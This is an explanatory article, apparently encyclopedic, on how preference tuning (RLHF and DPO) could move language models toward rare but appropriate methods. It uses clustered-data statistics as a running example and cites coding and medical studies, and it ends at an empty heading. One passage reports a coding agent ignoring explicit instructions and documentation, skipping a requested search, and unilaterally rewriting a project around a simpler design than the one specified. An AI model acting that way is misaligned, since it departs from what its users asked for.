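# Preference tuning towards rare but appropriate methods in foundation models

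## What preference tuning changes in a model

A foundation model is a large machine-learning model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The best known are language models, such as those behind ChatGPT. When asked how to solve a technical problem, a language model tends to suggest the method most common in its training data. That is usually decent advice, but sometimes it is wrong, and a specialist who knew the facts of the case would choose a rarer method.

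Preference tuning might correct this. Raters compare pairs of answers, and further training makes the preferred answers more probable relative to the rejected ones. The hope that this could bring out rare skills goes back at least to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023). As motivation, the paper describes steering coding assistants toward the "(potentially rare) high-quality coding ability" in their training data, but its experiments dealt with sentiment, summaries and dialogue. They left open whether a small set of judgements can teach a model to propose an uncommon method where it fits.

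### Pretraining and the probability of a method

A language model handles text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token of a text from the tokens before it, and training adjusts the model's numerical weights to reduce the error (Türkoğlu, 2026, *Large Language Models*). To write an answer, the model predicts a token, adds it to the text, and predicts the next one from the longer text. Pretraining rewards accurate prediction of what people wrote, without separately testing whether the method they wrote about was the right one.

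At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The conditional output distribution gives the probability of every possible output for a particular prompt. Changing the prompt, for example by adding "I have only eight schools" to a question about statistics, may shift these probabilities a lot or hardly at all.

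Any single answer has a minute probability. If an answer runs to 200 tokens and each has a probability of 0.8, the whole text comes to 0.8 to the power of 200, or about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. The useful quantity is therefore the method probability, the sum over all texts that use a given method in answer to the prompt:

P(method M | prompt x) = sum of π(y | x) over all answers y that use M

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to answer y after prompt x. An answer recommending a particular statistical test can be two lines or two pages long, with or without code, and the test's total probability is the sum over all such answers. There are too many to list, but we can estimate the total by drawing 1,000 answers, sorting them by the method they tell the user to apply, and counting each group. A method with a probability of 2% will appear about 20 times, give or take four or five.

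Preference tuning towards a method aims to change the method's probability, which is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that use it. Raters compare two texts at a time, and most of the texts that use the method are never rated. Training on the few that are rated helps only if the effect carries over to the rest.

### The running example: an effect in clustered data

Suppose an analyst is using data on pupils from several schools to test whether a teaching programme improved exam results. Pupils at the same school share teachers and a neighbourhood, so their results tend to be similar, and a thousand pupils from ten schools carry less information than a thousand unrelated pupils. Statisticians call the schools clusters. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022) gives a formula for the simplest case. With M observations per cluster and a correlation of ρ among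 them, the true variance of the estimate is 1 + (M − 1)ρ times the variance from the textbook formula. For 100 pupils per school and a correlation of only 0.05, the true variance is 5.95 times as large, so the textbook standard error is too small by a factor of about 2.4.

The common method, C, is regression with cluster-robust standard errors. It allows any pattern of dependence within a cluster and assumes independence between clusters. MacKinnon and colleagues describe it as routine in empirical microeconomics. Its usual justification assumes many clusters. With few clusters, the standard errors tend to be too small even if the whole sample is large, a problem restated in *Cluster-Robust Inference in Small Samples Using Bias Corrections* (Pesaran and Xie, 2026). The test then finds nonexistent effects more often than its nominal error rate allows.

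The rare method, R, is the wild cluster bootstrap. In its standard form it works like this:

1. Fit the regression on the assumption that the programme has no effect, and keep the residuals (the part of each result that the regression leaves unexplained).
2. Build an artificial data set by tossing a coin for each cluster and, on tails, flipping the sign of all its residuals together.
3. Compute the test statistic on the artificial data, and repeat the whole thing thousands of times.
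4. Take as the p-value the share of artificial statistics at least as extreme as the real one.

The artificial data have the same few clusters as the real data, so their test statistics tend to have much the same errors, and the comparison accounts for these errors.

MacKinnon and colleagues added meaningless variables to real data on American teenagers and counted how often each test gave a significant result at the 5% level. With nine regions as clusters, the usual version of C did so in 7.2 to 9.1% of trials and R in 4.9 to 6.8%, a modest improvement. In their analysis of the minimum wage and school enrolment, again with nine regions, the p-value rose from 0.013 under C to 0.043 under R. The switch may also leave the conclusion unchanged. In *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked* (2026), a study with 22 clusters, the bootstrap raised the p-value of the main result from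 0.0002 to 0.0018, far below the usual thresholds.

The boundary between when to use C and when to use R is not sharp. MacKinnon and colleagues stress that no fixed number of clusters makes C safe. It can be fairly reliable with 20 clusters and unreliable with 200, for instance when one cluster is much larger than the others. R, in turn, becomes unreliable when very few clusters receive the treatment. The same researchers advise running the bootstrap almost always, if only as a check. But with many similar clusters, the two methods give very similar answers, and an analyst who uses only C loses little. The example therefore makes the simplifying assumption that the specialist chooses R when there are few enough clusters for the methods to give different answers, and C otherwise. "Appropriate" means what that specialist would choose.

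The numbers that go with the example are invented. For every prompt of this kind, the model proposes C with a probability of 97%, R with 2% and something else with 1%, and R is appropriate in one case in ten. (The "something else" might be a newer bias correction, such as the one that Pesaran and Xie found to perform comparably to the wild bootstrap.) Out of 1,000 requests, the model's proposals would on average fall like this:

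| The model proposes | R is appropriate (100 requests) | C is appropriate (900 requests) |
|---|---|---|
| C | 97 | 873 |
| R | 2 | 18 |
| Something else | 1 | 9 |

Assuming that the model is equally likely to propose R on every prompt is a strong assumption. It means the model has a 2% chance of proposing R whether the analyst mentions eight schools or eight hundred, so 18 of its 20 proposals of R are for prompts that don't need it.

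### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

The most direct way to change a pretrained model is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), further training that imitates example answers and involves no comparisons. Here, SFT needs people who can write good answers recommending R to analysts with few clusters, which the model would then learn to reproduce. Rafailov and colleagues note that relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, which is much of the appeal of preference data.

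A preference pair consists of two answers to one prompt and a judgement of which is better. In the example, the prompt describes a study of eight schools, one answer recommends R, the other recommends C, and a rater picks one. If several raters judge the same pair, q is the share who prefer the answer recommending R. Most data sets do not include q. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) observe in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that the great majority rely on a single rater or publish only the majority verdict. When only the verdict is published, a majority of 51% looks the same as one of 99%.

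To turn judgements into something a model can train on, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer a hidden score s and makes the chance of preferring answer A to answer B a logistic function of the score difference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

An answer has a 50% chance of being preferred to another with the same score. A lead of one point raises the chance to 73%, two points to 88% and four points to 98%. The formula also works in reverse. If 80% of raters prefer R's answer, the odds are 4 to 1 and R's lead is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. Only the differences between scores matter, because adding ten points to the score of every answer to a prompt changes no prediction.

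This is a substantial assumption about people. If 80% of raters prefer A to B and 80% prefer B to a third answer, C′, the odds multiply and the model predicts that 94% will prefer A to C′. Raters who judge one pair by correctness and the next by readability may not follow that prediction. Unanimity would imply an infinite lead, but Chen and colleagues warn against treating a single rater's vote for R as unanimity, because it is weak evidence that everyone would vote for R.

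### Training on the judgements

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the preference pairs in two stages. Developers first train a reward model, a network that scores answers to a prompt. They use the Bradley–Terry formula to train it to score preferred answers above rejected ones. The language model then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the language model toward high-scoring answers.

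Left to itself, this second stage could drag the model a long way from where it began. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the model as it stood before preference tuning, usually after SFT. That copy is the reference model, and training maximises

average score − β × average of log(π(y | x) / πref(y | x))

where πref is the reference model's distribution and both averages run over the answers that the tuned model generates. The second term is a penalty for straying, and beta (β) sets its strength. Take an answer that has become ten times as probable as it was in the reference model. Its logarithm is 2.3, so with a beta of 1 it costs 2.3 points of score, and with a beta of 0.1 only 0.23. A small beta allows large changes. The balance between score and penalty has an exact solution, which later serves to work out how far R's 2% can rise.

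Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for answers like those it was trained on, and without the penalty the language model may suffer mode collapse, in which it concentrates its outputs on a few answers more than the task warrants. Both are good reasons, but for the analyst with eight schools, the reference model itself needs correcting, and the penalty keeps the tuned model close to it.

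Direct preference optimization (DPO), which the same researchers introduced, does without the separate reward model. In RLHF, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) puts the contrast, preference data train a reward model that in turn trains the language model, whereas in DPO they train the language model directly. For each pair, with w the preferred and l the rejected answer, DPO minimises

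loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(w) / πref(w)) − log(π(l) / πref(l))])

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. The language model's own departure from the reference model, multiplied by beta, plays the part of the score. At the start the two models are identical, the bracket is zero, σ gives one half and the loss is 0.69. Suppose that training then makes w ten times as probable relative to l as it used to be, with a beta of 0.1. The bracket becomes 2.3, σ gives 0.56, and the loss falls to 0.58. So the pair still pushes in the same direction, only a little less hard.

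The bracket in the DPO loss measures change in the relative probability of the two texts. If the text recommending R starts out fifty times less probable than the text recommending C, a tenfold gain relative to C's text lowers the loss but still leaves R's text five times less probable. DPO can therefore lower its loss without changing the model's default answer.

DPO is nonetheless a reasonable candidate for a small project. It needs no new answers from the model during training, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it as simpler to implement and more stable to train than RLHF. Türkoğlu reports that in the original comparison on summaries, judged by GPT-4, DPO had a win rate of about 61%, against 57% for PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Those models had at most six billion parameters, and writing a summary people like is quite different from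 choosing a statistical test.

Verifiable-reward training replaces the rater with an automatic check of the answer and uses the result as the reward for reinforcement learning. Türkoğlu cites DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with rules that checked the accuracy and format of its answers. Its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The approach needs a reliable check, which the answer key provides for competition problems. The analyst's question has no answer key, although a program could in principle simulate clustered data that contain no effect and count how often the proposed test finds one.

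All of these methods start from an existing model, so a correction after pretraining looks cheap. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and its preference-tuned successor, Türkoğlu gives 3,640 units of computation for pretraining, 4.9 for SFT and 60 for reinforcement learning. SFT and reinforcement learning together therefore took less than 2% as much computation as pretraining. These figures leave out the cost of human judgements, which may be the larger expense when only specialists can judge the question.

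### The six premises

The proposal is to collect a small set of preference pairs in which the appropriate answer uses the rare method, and to tune the model on them. It rests on six premises, and the discussion takes them in this order:

1. The model's habit is an error: a 97% share for C departs from what the cases call for, and does not merely reflect how often C is right.
2. Preferences can move the probabilities far enough to make R the usual proposal where it is appropriate, starting from 2% and against the pull of the reference model.
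3. Few judgements suffice, so that a set small enough for specialists to produce also changes the answers to prompts outside it.
4. The model learns when the rare method applies, and proposes R for eight schools without also proposing it for eight hundred.
5. Raters recognise the rare method as right in the cases where it is, even if the common one looks more familiar to them.
6. The model can produce the rare method at all, in a correct form and often enough for training to have something to reinforce.

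## When favouring common methods is a bias

The model in the running example proposes cluster-robust standard errors (C) 97% of the time and the wild cluster bootstrap (R) 2% of the time. Those percentages alone don't show an error. If one analyst in fifty needed R, and the model proposed it to exactly those analysts, 2% would be the right rate.

### Three ways for a method to be rare

A method can be rare in three senses: few training texts about that class of problem use it, the model seldom uses it (its method probability is low), or few cases need it. These three frequencies can differ. In the example, R makes up 2% of the outputs, but 10% of the cases need it, and its share of the training texts might be 4% or 15%.

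How often a method appears in training texts is a poor guide to how often it is needed, because people write about methods for many reasons besides fit. Older methods have had more time to accumulate tutorials, and published studies describe the methods researchers used, whether or not those methods were appropriate. People also write less about failures. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) quotes Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who worked with GPT-5 Pro on the Erdős problems, a famous collection of mathematical questions. Sawhney and Sellke found that models are often overconfident in the power of existing methods, which they think is unsurprising because the mathematical literature seldom explains why a more obvious strategy doesn't work.

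A model's outputs can also favour common methods more than its training texts do. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) gave eight language models general programming tasks without naming a programming language, and the models used Python for 90 to 97% of them. Yet Python did not have the most contributors on GitHub, a large public store of code, until 2024. The researchers suspect that model developers favour Python when they select training data or in the training that follows, but this is a guess, since most developers keep their data secret. Raters who like familiar answers could also add to the imbalance.

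Preference tuning acts only on a model's outputs. To know whether the outputs need correcting, we have to compare each one with what that case requires.

### Matching people and choosing well

There are two standards for judging a model's output distribution. Under frequency matching, the model should propose each method as often as people use it when answering the same prompt. Under appropriate choice, it should propose the method an informed specialist would choose in that case. A model that matches frequencies perfectly can still propose methods that the specialist would not choose.

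Pretraining trains a model to match the frequencies in its data. Suppose that 70% of analysts with eight schools use C anyway and 30% use R. If we treat the choice of method as a single prediction, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the method the analyst wrote, just as it is for each token in pretraining. A model that gives C 70% and R 30% has an average loss of 0.61, the lowest possible. A model that gives R 97% and C 3%, as the specialist would want, has an average loss of 2.46, so pretraining would push it back towards the analysts' mistake.

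Matching the overall frequency of need isn't enough either. Out of 1,000 requests, of which 100 need R, four imaginary models would do as follows:

| The model's habit | Proposals of R | Appropriate proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Always proposes C | 0 | 900 |
| Proposes R 2% of the time on every prompt (the running example) | 20 | 875 |
| Proposes R 10% of the time on every prompt, and otherwise C | 100 | 820 |
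| Proposes R in the 100 cases that need it, and otherwise C | 100 | 1,000 |

Two of these models each propose R 100 times. One is right every time, while the other gives worse advice than a model that never proposes R. A project that measured success by how often its model proposed R could therefore count an increase from 2% to 10% as a success while leaving the average user worse off.

Frequency matching is still the right aim for some purposes, such as predicting what a population of analysts would do, and some models are deliberately fine-tuned for it. But an analyst asking for advice wants an appropriate choice.

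### From a 60/40 lean to 100/0

A model's answers depend on both its probabilities and how the software uses them to pick each token. The software raises each token's probability p to the power 1/T, where T is a setting called temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one before picking. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay the same. Lower temperatures exaggerate the differences between them, and at zero the software always picks the most probable token.

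Suppose a model, given some prompt, has a 60% probability of choosing method C and a 40% probability of choosing method R, and a single token decides the choice. At a temperature of 1, about 600 of 1,000 users get C and 400 get R. C's share rises to 69% at a temperature of 0.5 and 88% at 0.2. At zero, all 1,000 users get C however small its lead, so a 51/49 split would give the same result.

Always proposing C may be the best policy for each individual user. If C has a 60% chance of being right and the prompt gives no further information, this policy is right 60% of the time, whereas proposing C and R at random in a 60/40 ratio is right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Across all users, however, R is never proposed, even to the 400 who needed it.

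Because answers run to many tokens, the most probable first token need not belong to the most probable method. If answers recommending C begin in three different ways, with probabilities of 25%, 20% and 15%, and every answer recommending R begins in the same way, with 40%, then a temperature of zero gives R every time, even though C has a total probability of 60%. In practice, a temperature of zero also does not guarantee a single answer. When Twist and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini at that setting for the first code of a web server, 73% of the answers used JavaScript and 27% used Python. One probable reason is that hosted models are not exactly reproducible, and tiny numerical differences between runs can change which of two almost equally probable tokens is chosen.

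Raising the temperature does little to help a rare method. In the running example, going from 1 to 1.5 would raise R's share from 2% to 6.7%, but it would do so on every prompt, whether or not R suits it, and appropriate proposals would fall from 875 to about 808. In the same experiment, Qwen-2.5-Coder used Python for a trading platform in every answer at every temperature up to 1.5.

### Hard cases for the notion of bias

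Prompts often omit the fact that determines which method is right. For example, an analyst asks how to get standard errors for pupils in schools but doesn't mention how many schools there are. The common method, C, is right in nine out of ten such cases, so it looks like a sensible default, and a model that proposes it has made no mistake given the information it had.

The better default depends on how harmful each error is, as well as how often each method is needed. If 10% of cases need R, C is the better default only as long as wrongly using C does less than nine times as much harm as wrongly using R. Wrongly using R with many similar clusters wastes some computing time, while wrongly using C with few clusters can mean publishing an effect that doesn't exist. This may be part of why MacKinnon and colleagues advise running the bootstrap almost always. The model could also ask how many schools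 there are, or answer for both cases in two sentences. In the medical test from *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025), 53 of the 100 questions let the test-taker seek more information.

Sometimes two methods work equally well, as in the six choices of style or structure that *Precedent or Intent?* (2026) gave to four coding agents (language models that edit and run code in a software project). One choice was whether to name the fields of a response in snake_case (lower-case words joined by underscores). The agents were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol. With no existing code to follow, they made their default choice in 359 of 360 trials, and all four had the same default on every question.

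That output distribution is about as lopsided as possible, but it is hard to identify a user who is worse off, since most programmers could work with either option and a team benefits from consistency. When six existing parts of the project already used the opposite option, the agents followed the project in 359 of 360 runs. Evidence in a model's context can therefore override a near-certain default almost completely. The experiment covers models from 2026, but it shows only that they choose one option often, since neither option was wrong until the project had adopted one.

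Uniform defaults can still do harm across many users. Twist and colleagues worry about a feedback loop in which models recommend established tools, people publish more code that uses them, and the next models train on that code. This is a reason to want variety across users, but it doesn't give any particular user a reason to prefer the rarer tool.

A rare method may also be technically better but too hard for the user to maintain. A program written in Rust, a language built for speed and memory safety, may run many times faster than its Python equivalent. But if nobody in a three-person team knows Rust, the trouble caused by the first bug after the consultant leaves could outweigh the benefit of the speed. The specialist who defines "appropriate" knows the facts of the case, including the team's skills, so Python is the appropriate choice here. Prompts rarely describe the team, however.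 A judge who sees only a request for fast trading software will mark Python as wrong, even though the model may have chosen correctly for the typical person who asks.

### Programming languages and libraries

The evidence on programming is also weaker because facts about the user are missing. Twist and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5-turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku, Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B, Qwen-2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-LLM, all from 2022 to 2024. They used each model's default settings and added no background instructions.

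Python's share was 90 to 97% on the general tasks, which came from six standard collections of programming problems. This shows only that the models often chose Python, not that they were biased towards it, because Python is a good language for most short exercises. Its share also fell when the tasks changed, and on one collection drawn from real Java code, both Claude models used Java more often than Python.

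In a harder test, the researchers described five projects for which they considered Python a poor choice: a web server for many simultaneous requests, a graphical application for several operating systems, a low-latency trading platform, a library for parallel processing, and a system-level tool. Each of the eight models answered each description 100 times. Python was the most used language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project (58%). JavaScript was the most used in eight, and no model used Rust. For the trading platform, five models used Python in every answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the main exception, using Java in 63% of its answers and C++ in 30%.

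Python may have been an appropriate choice. The project descriptions were one sentence long and gave no information about the user. The researchers called Python suboptimal based on the type of project, citing general comparisons of programming languages, and did not measure the generated programs against alternatives. They also acknowledge that Python is easy to read, is quick for prototypes, and has well-maintained libraries. The prompts asked for the initial code, and many good engineers would write a first version in Python.

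More telling is that the models contradicted their own advice. The researchers asked them to list the best languages for the same projects in order. In only 7 of 40 cases was the top recommendation also the language that the model used most. The researchers then told two of the models to rank the languages first and use the ranking when writing the code. GPT-4o-mini changed like this:

| Project | Top recommendation | Most used by default | Most used after ranking |
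|---|---|---|---|
| Web server | Go | JavaScript (73%) | Go (98%) |
| Graphical application | JavaScript | JavaScript (72%) | JavaScript (96%) |
| Trading platform | C++ | Python (100%) | C++ (100%) |
| Parallel processing | C++ | Python (99%) | Rust (61%) |
| System-level tool | C | Python (81%) | C (100%) |

Across both models and three prompt wordings that asked for some thought about the programming language, the language the model ranked first became the one it used most in 23 of 30 cases. This is decent evidence of an error, since GPT-4o-mini had ranked Python fifth for the trading platform and still used it every time, and adding one sentence to the prompt was enough to change that. If a sentence can correct the choice, preference tuning has to do better than the sentence, or at least work for users who don't know to write it.

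The results on libraries, packages of ready-made code, are weaker. The researchers gave each model 525 Python tasks, collected three answers per task, and compared the libraries the answers imported with those in a reference solution. NumPy, a popular library for numerical work, was the clearest case of overuse. Of the tasks for which a model imported NumPy, 35 to 45%, depending on the model, had reference solutions that didn't use it. One of the tasks asks only for the averages of some lists of random integers, which Python can compute without NumPy.

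A reference solution is only one of many good solutions, and importing NumPy needlessly usually matters little. The main prompt also required at least one outside library, although two models kept much the same preferences when the researchers dropped this requirement. The results show that models chose NumPy often and sometimes needlessly, but there is little sign that this did harm. Each model used 32 to 39 of the thousands of libraries available, which the researchers see as a lack of diversity, but the reference solutions used only 34.

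Their comparison of old and new libraries has a similar problem. The models used Flask, from 2010, in 88% of answers for a web server, and the newer FastAPI in 9%. The case for FastAPI rests on how fast it gains stars, which are GitHub's "likes", but this measures recent popularity rather than which library suited the task.

Agents may choose libraries differently when they work in real projects. Twist and Zhang (2025), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 26,760 code changes that agents had proposed to existing projects and found that 29.5% imported a library. Twist and colleagues cite this work as early evidence that agents use more diverse libraries in such settings. Again, we can't tell from import counts whether the choices were good.

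### Familiar tools against instructions

An explicit instruction removes most of the doubt about what the user needs. If the user names a tool and the tool works, using another one is inappropriate. Trehan and Chopra saw language models do this repeatedly when they had them attempt four machine-learning research projects, from idea to finished paper. Gemini 2.5 Pro did the planning and evaluation. Claude Code, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, ran the experiments and wrote the text. Three projects failed. The fourth produced a paper accepted at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors.

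The coding agent kept using an outdated command for Modal, a cloud computing service, although the instructions and the updated documentation gave the current one. When told to search for the latest version of a library, it installed a well-known release without searching. It also loaded a data set as if the columns had standard names, despite an instruction to handle the fields properly. In response, the researchers left such details out of the early plans and supplied the documentation when the agent ran the experiments. Even then, when something broke, the agent often treated the libraries as the cause and went back to the old versions.

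Some substitutions were larger. In one project, the agent had to combine a specific model of an environment with a planning method based on tree search. With 1% of the training steps complete and the session running into its limits, it announced a new strategy and began rewriting the program around a simpler, standard reinforcement-learning design.

These are the clearest inappropriate choices in the programming evidence. Trehan and Chopra report a case study without rates, so it doesn't show how common such choices are. Their explanation, that memorised patterns override the prompt, is plausible but untested. Long sessions also made the agent lose track of earlier decisions, and it switched to a simpler design under time pressure. The agents in *Precedent or Intent?* used newer models and had six examples in the project to copy, and either difference could explain why they deferred to the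 project so reliably.

### Medical cases with a misleading pattern

Psychologists call it the Einstellung effect when a familiar solution keeps people from finding a better one. Kim and colleagues designed a medical test to provoke this effect. In one question, a patient who takes blood thinners is less alert than usual, which normally suggests bleeding in the brain and calls for a scan. But this patient was born without a brain, so such bleeding is impossible, and the right answer is to gather more information.

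The questions require only basic medical knowledge, and the five physicians who took the test averaged 66%. The best models in the study scored about 50%, with DeepSeek-R1 at 52% and OpenAI's o1 at 48%. Each question includes the fact that decides the answer, so a model that follows the familiar pattern instead has made an inappropriate choice.

The gap has since closed. *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving* (Shidara, Prem and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on the same questions. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 75%, and its score and those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 Fast did not differ significantly from the physicians'. On the 20 questions that most of the physicians had missed, Claude Opus 4.1 was consistently right on 11 and consistently wrong on five. That comparison favours the model, because the researchers chose questions the physicians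 had done badly on. The questions are also public, so newer models may have been trained on them. Still, the improvement is large, and it is evidence against the habit being a fixed property of language models.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*, reached a more discouraging result with 5,383 pairs of cases. Each pair starts from a patient's story with a known diagnosis. A language model then replaces only the few findings that separate this diagnosis from a rival one, so that the rival becomes correct. Four physicians checked 1,500 of the pairs and judged 96.1% of them valid. The main measure is how often a model that diagnosed the original case correctly gives the altered case the same, now wrong, diagnosis. GPT-5 did so in 51.9% of these pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 60.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 43.0%. GPT-5 got the altered case right in only about 29%.

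These too are inappropriate choices, but commonness may not be the cause. The researchers selected cases in which the two diagnoses were almost equally likely in the source data, so the original diagnosis was not generally more likely. A model that reads carelessly would fail the test even if it had no preference for common diseases. However, error rates were highest for conditions such as pulmonary embolism and early HIV infection, whose symptoms overlap with those of flu or anxiety, and this is consistent with a bias towards common diagnoses.

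Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the physicians on the questions by Kim and colleagues but failed on most of the traps in the pairs by Chen, Zhu and colleagues. The questions contain one obvious fact and list the right answer among the options, whereas the pairs depend on subtler findings. If that explains the difference, newer models might well detect that an analyst has only eight schools but still miss that one of two hundred clusters is far larger than the rest.

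## How preferences move probability between methods

Suppose the model's usual answer is wrong, at least for the analyst with eight schools. Preference tuning then has to raise the wild cluster bootstrap (R) from 2% to most of the answers on that prompt, while the penalty for moving away from the reference model limits the increase. The standard training objective has an exact solution, so we can calculate what R's share of the answers would be if training reached it.

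### The optimum for a single answer

For one prompt, training maximises the average score minus beta times the average of log(π/πref). Rafailov and colleagues give the distribution that achieves this:

π*(y | x) = πref(y | x) × exp(s(y) / β) / Z(x)

Here s(y) is the score of answer y, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. An answer's probability after tuning is proportional to its probability before tuning times a factor that grows exponentially with its score.

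*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short proof using calculus. If a small amount of probability moves from one answer to another, the average score changes in proportion to the difference between their scores, and the penalty changes in proportion to beta times the difference between their values of log(π/πref). At the best distribution no such move can help, so s(y) − β × log(π(y)/πref(y)) must be the same for every answer. Solving for π(y) gives the formula. This optimum is unique. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that any other distribution falls short of it by beta times its divergence from the optimum, a measure of difference that is zero only when two distributions are identical.

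Switching completely to R carries a finite penalty. Going from 2% to 100% makes R's answers fifty times as probable, and the natural logarithm of 50 is 3.9, so the penalty is 3.9 times beta, in points of score. Suppose that R's answers score 1.39 points more than all the others, the lead that corresponds to 80% of raters preferring them. With a beta of 1, the penalty for a full switch exceeds the gain in score, and R's optimal share is below 8%. With a beta of 0.1, the penalty is only 0.39 points, and R's optimal share is above 99.99%.

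### From single answers to methods

The formula covers single texts, whereas the analyst cares about the method. Adding up the tuned probabilities of all texts that use method M gives

P*(M | x) = Pref(M | x) × A(M) / Z(x)

where A(M) is the average of exp(s(y)/β) over the texts that use M, weighted by how likely the reference model is to write each one. The odds of R against C, regression with cluster-robust standard errors, therefore change by a factor of A(R)/A(C). If all texts using the same method have the same score, A(M) is just exp(score/β), and a method behaves like a single answer.

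If scores vary within a method, its best texts count for more than its average ones, especially when beta is small. Suppose that all of C's answers score 0, while half of R's score 0.5 because they are clearly written and the other half score −0.5. Both methods average 0. With a beta of 1, the odds of R against C rise by a factor of only 1.13. With a beta of 0.1, they rise 74-fold, from 1:48.5 to about 1.5:1, which makes R the usual proposal, and nearly all of its probability goes to the clearly written answers. C could gain in the same way if its answers varied more, so differences in writing can determine which method the model proposes most often.

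In an actual training run, how preferences between texts affect the probability of methods also depends on whether an update on one rated text carries over to unrated texts that use the same method. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, offer some evidence that it does. They took correct solutions that Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct wrote for mathematics problems, had another language model sort them by method, and calculated how a small update in favour of one solution would change the probability of another. Solutions that used the same method tended to rise together, while links between different methods were weak or negative. This is encouraging for preference tuning towards rare methods, but the study covers one fairly small model, and the calculation holds only for small updates to answers to the same problem.

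### The odds formula

For two answers, Z(x) cancels. The Bradley–Terry model turns the share of raters who prefer R's answer, q, into a difference in scores, the logarithm of q/(1 − q). Putting this into the optimum gives

tuned odds of R to C = reference odds × (q / (1 − q))^(1/β)

Chen and colleagues prove this for a pair of texts under perfect training with either RLHF or DPO. Applying their result to methods requires assuming that all answers recommending R share one score and all answers recommending C share another.

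DPO can reach the same odds without a reward model because votes for R and votes for C push the odds in opposite directions. In the gradient that Rafailov and colleagues derive, each push is stronger the more wrongly the model ranks the pair. If the model predicts that a share p of raters will prefer R, each vote for R pushes with strength 1 − p and each vote for C with strength p. With 80% of the votes for R, the pushes balance when 0.8 × (1 − p) equals 0.2 × p, so p is 0.8 and the lead is 1.39 points. In DPO, the lead is beta times the logarithm of the factor by which the odds have changed, so with a beta of 0.1 the odds must have grown by a factor of exp(13.9), or about a million.

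In the running example, the reference odds of R to C are 2 to 97, or 1 to 48.5. For R to become as likely as C, q has to be about 0.60 with a beta of 0.1, 0.87 with a beta of 0.5, and 0.98 with a beta of 1. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summaries, so this range covers ordinary practice. The table gives R's share of the answers that use either R or C.

| Raters who prefer R (q) | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
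|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.04% | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 60% | 54% | 4.4% | 3.0% |
| 70% | 99% | 10% | 4.6% |
| 80% | 99.995% | 25% | 7.6% |
| 90% | over 99.999% | 63% | 16% |
| 98% | over 99.999% | 98% | 50% |

So the second premise holds in the ideal case. If beta is small, a modest majority of raters preferring R is enough to make it the usual proposal, even from a starting probability of 2%. With a beta of 1, R would not become the usual proposal even if nine raters in ten preferred it.

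Tuning can overshoot as easily as it can fall short. With a beta of 0.1 and a q of 0.8, the odds become about 21,600 to 1 in favour of R. For the analyst with eight schools, that is roughly what the specialist wants. But R itself can be unreliable when very few schools received the programme. If a fifth of the raters preferred C for that reason, the tuned model would still almost never use C. Beta acts on the raters' odds as temperature acts on token probabilities. A beta of 1 leaves the raters' 4 to 1 split as it is, and a beta of 0.1 raises it to the tenth power.

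Huang and colleagues prove a general version of this for methods. For any target probability below 100%, the optimum puts at least that much probability on a single method once its lead in score is large enough relative to beta. In the running example, R reaches 99% against C when its lead is about 8.5 times beta. If beta is 0.1, R has that lead when only 70% of raters prefer it to C.

The outcome is also very sensitive to errors in q. With a beta of 0.1, R's share is 13% if 55% of raters prefer it and 91% if 65% do. A panel of 20 raters is too small to distinguish these cases, because the standard error of a preference rate near 60% is about 11 percentage points. If raters mildly prefer C, with 60% choosing it, R falls from one answer in 50 to about one in 2,800.

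Dymetman argues that developers should choose a target share and work out beta from it, because the same beta gives different results from different starting points. He considers an automatic check that gives 1 point to valid answers and 0 to the rest. To make 90% of answers valid, beta should be about 0.23 if 10% of the reference model's answers are valid and 0.45 if half are. The same approach works for the running example. If 80% of raters prefer R, a beta of 0.82 gives R a share of 10% and a beta of 0.23 gives it 90%. The calculation requires an estimate of R's starting probability.

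Repeating the tuning has the same effect as lowering beta. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) shows this for training in rounds, where the model produced by each round is the reference model for the next. With a beta of 1 and 80% of raters preferring R, each round multiplies R's odds by 4. After three rounds, the odds are 64 times as high, at 1.3 to 1. The penalty therefore limits how far the model moves in one round, but a series of rounds can move it much further.

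### When both methods earn the same reward

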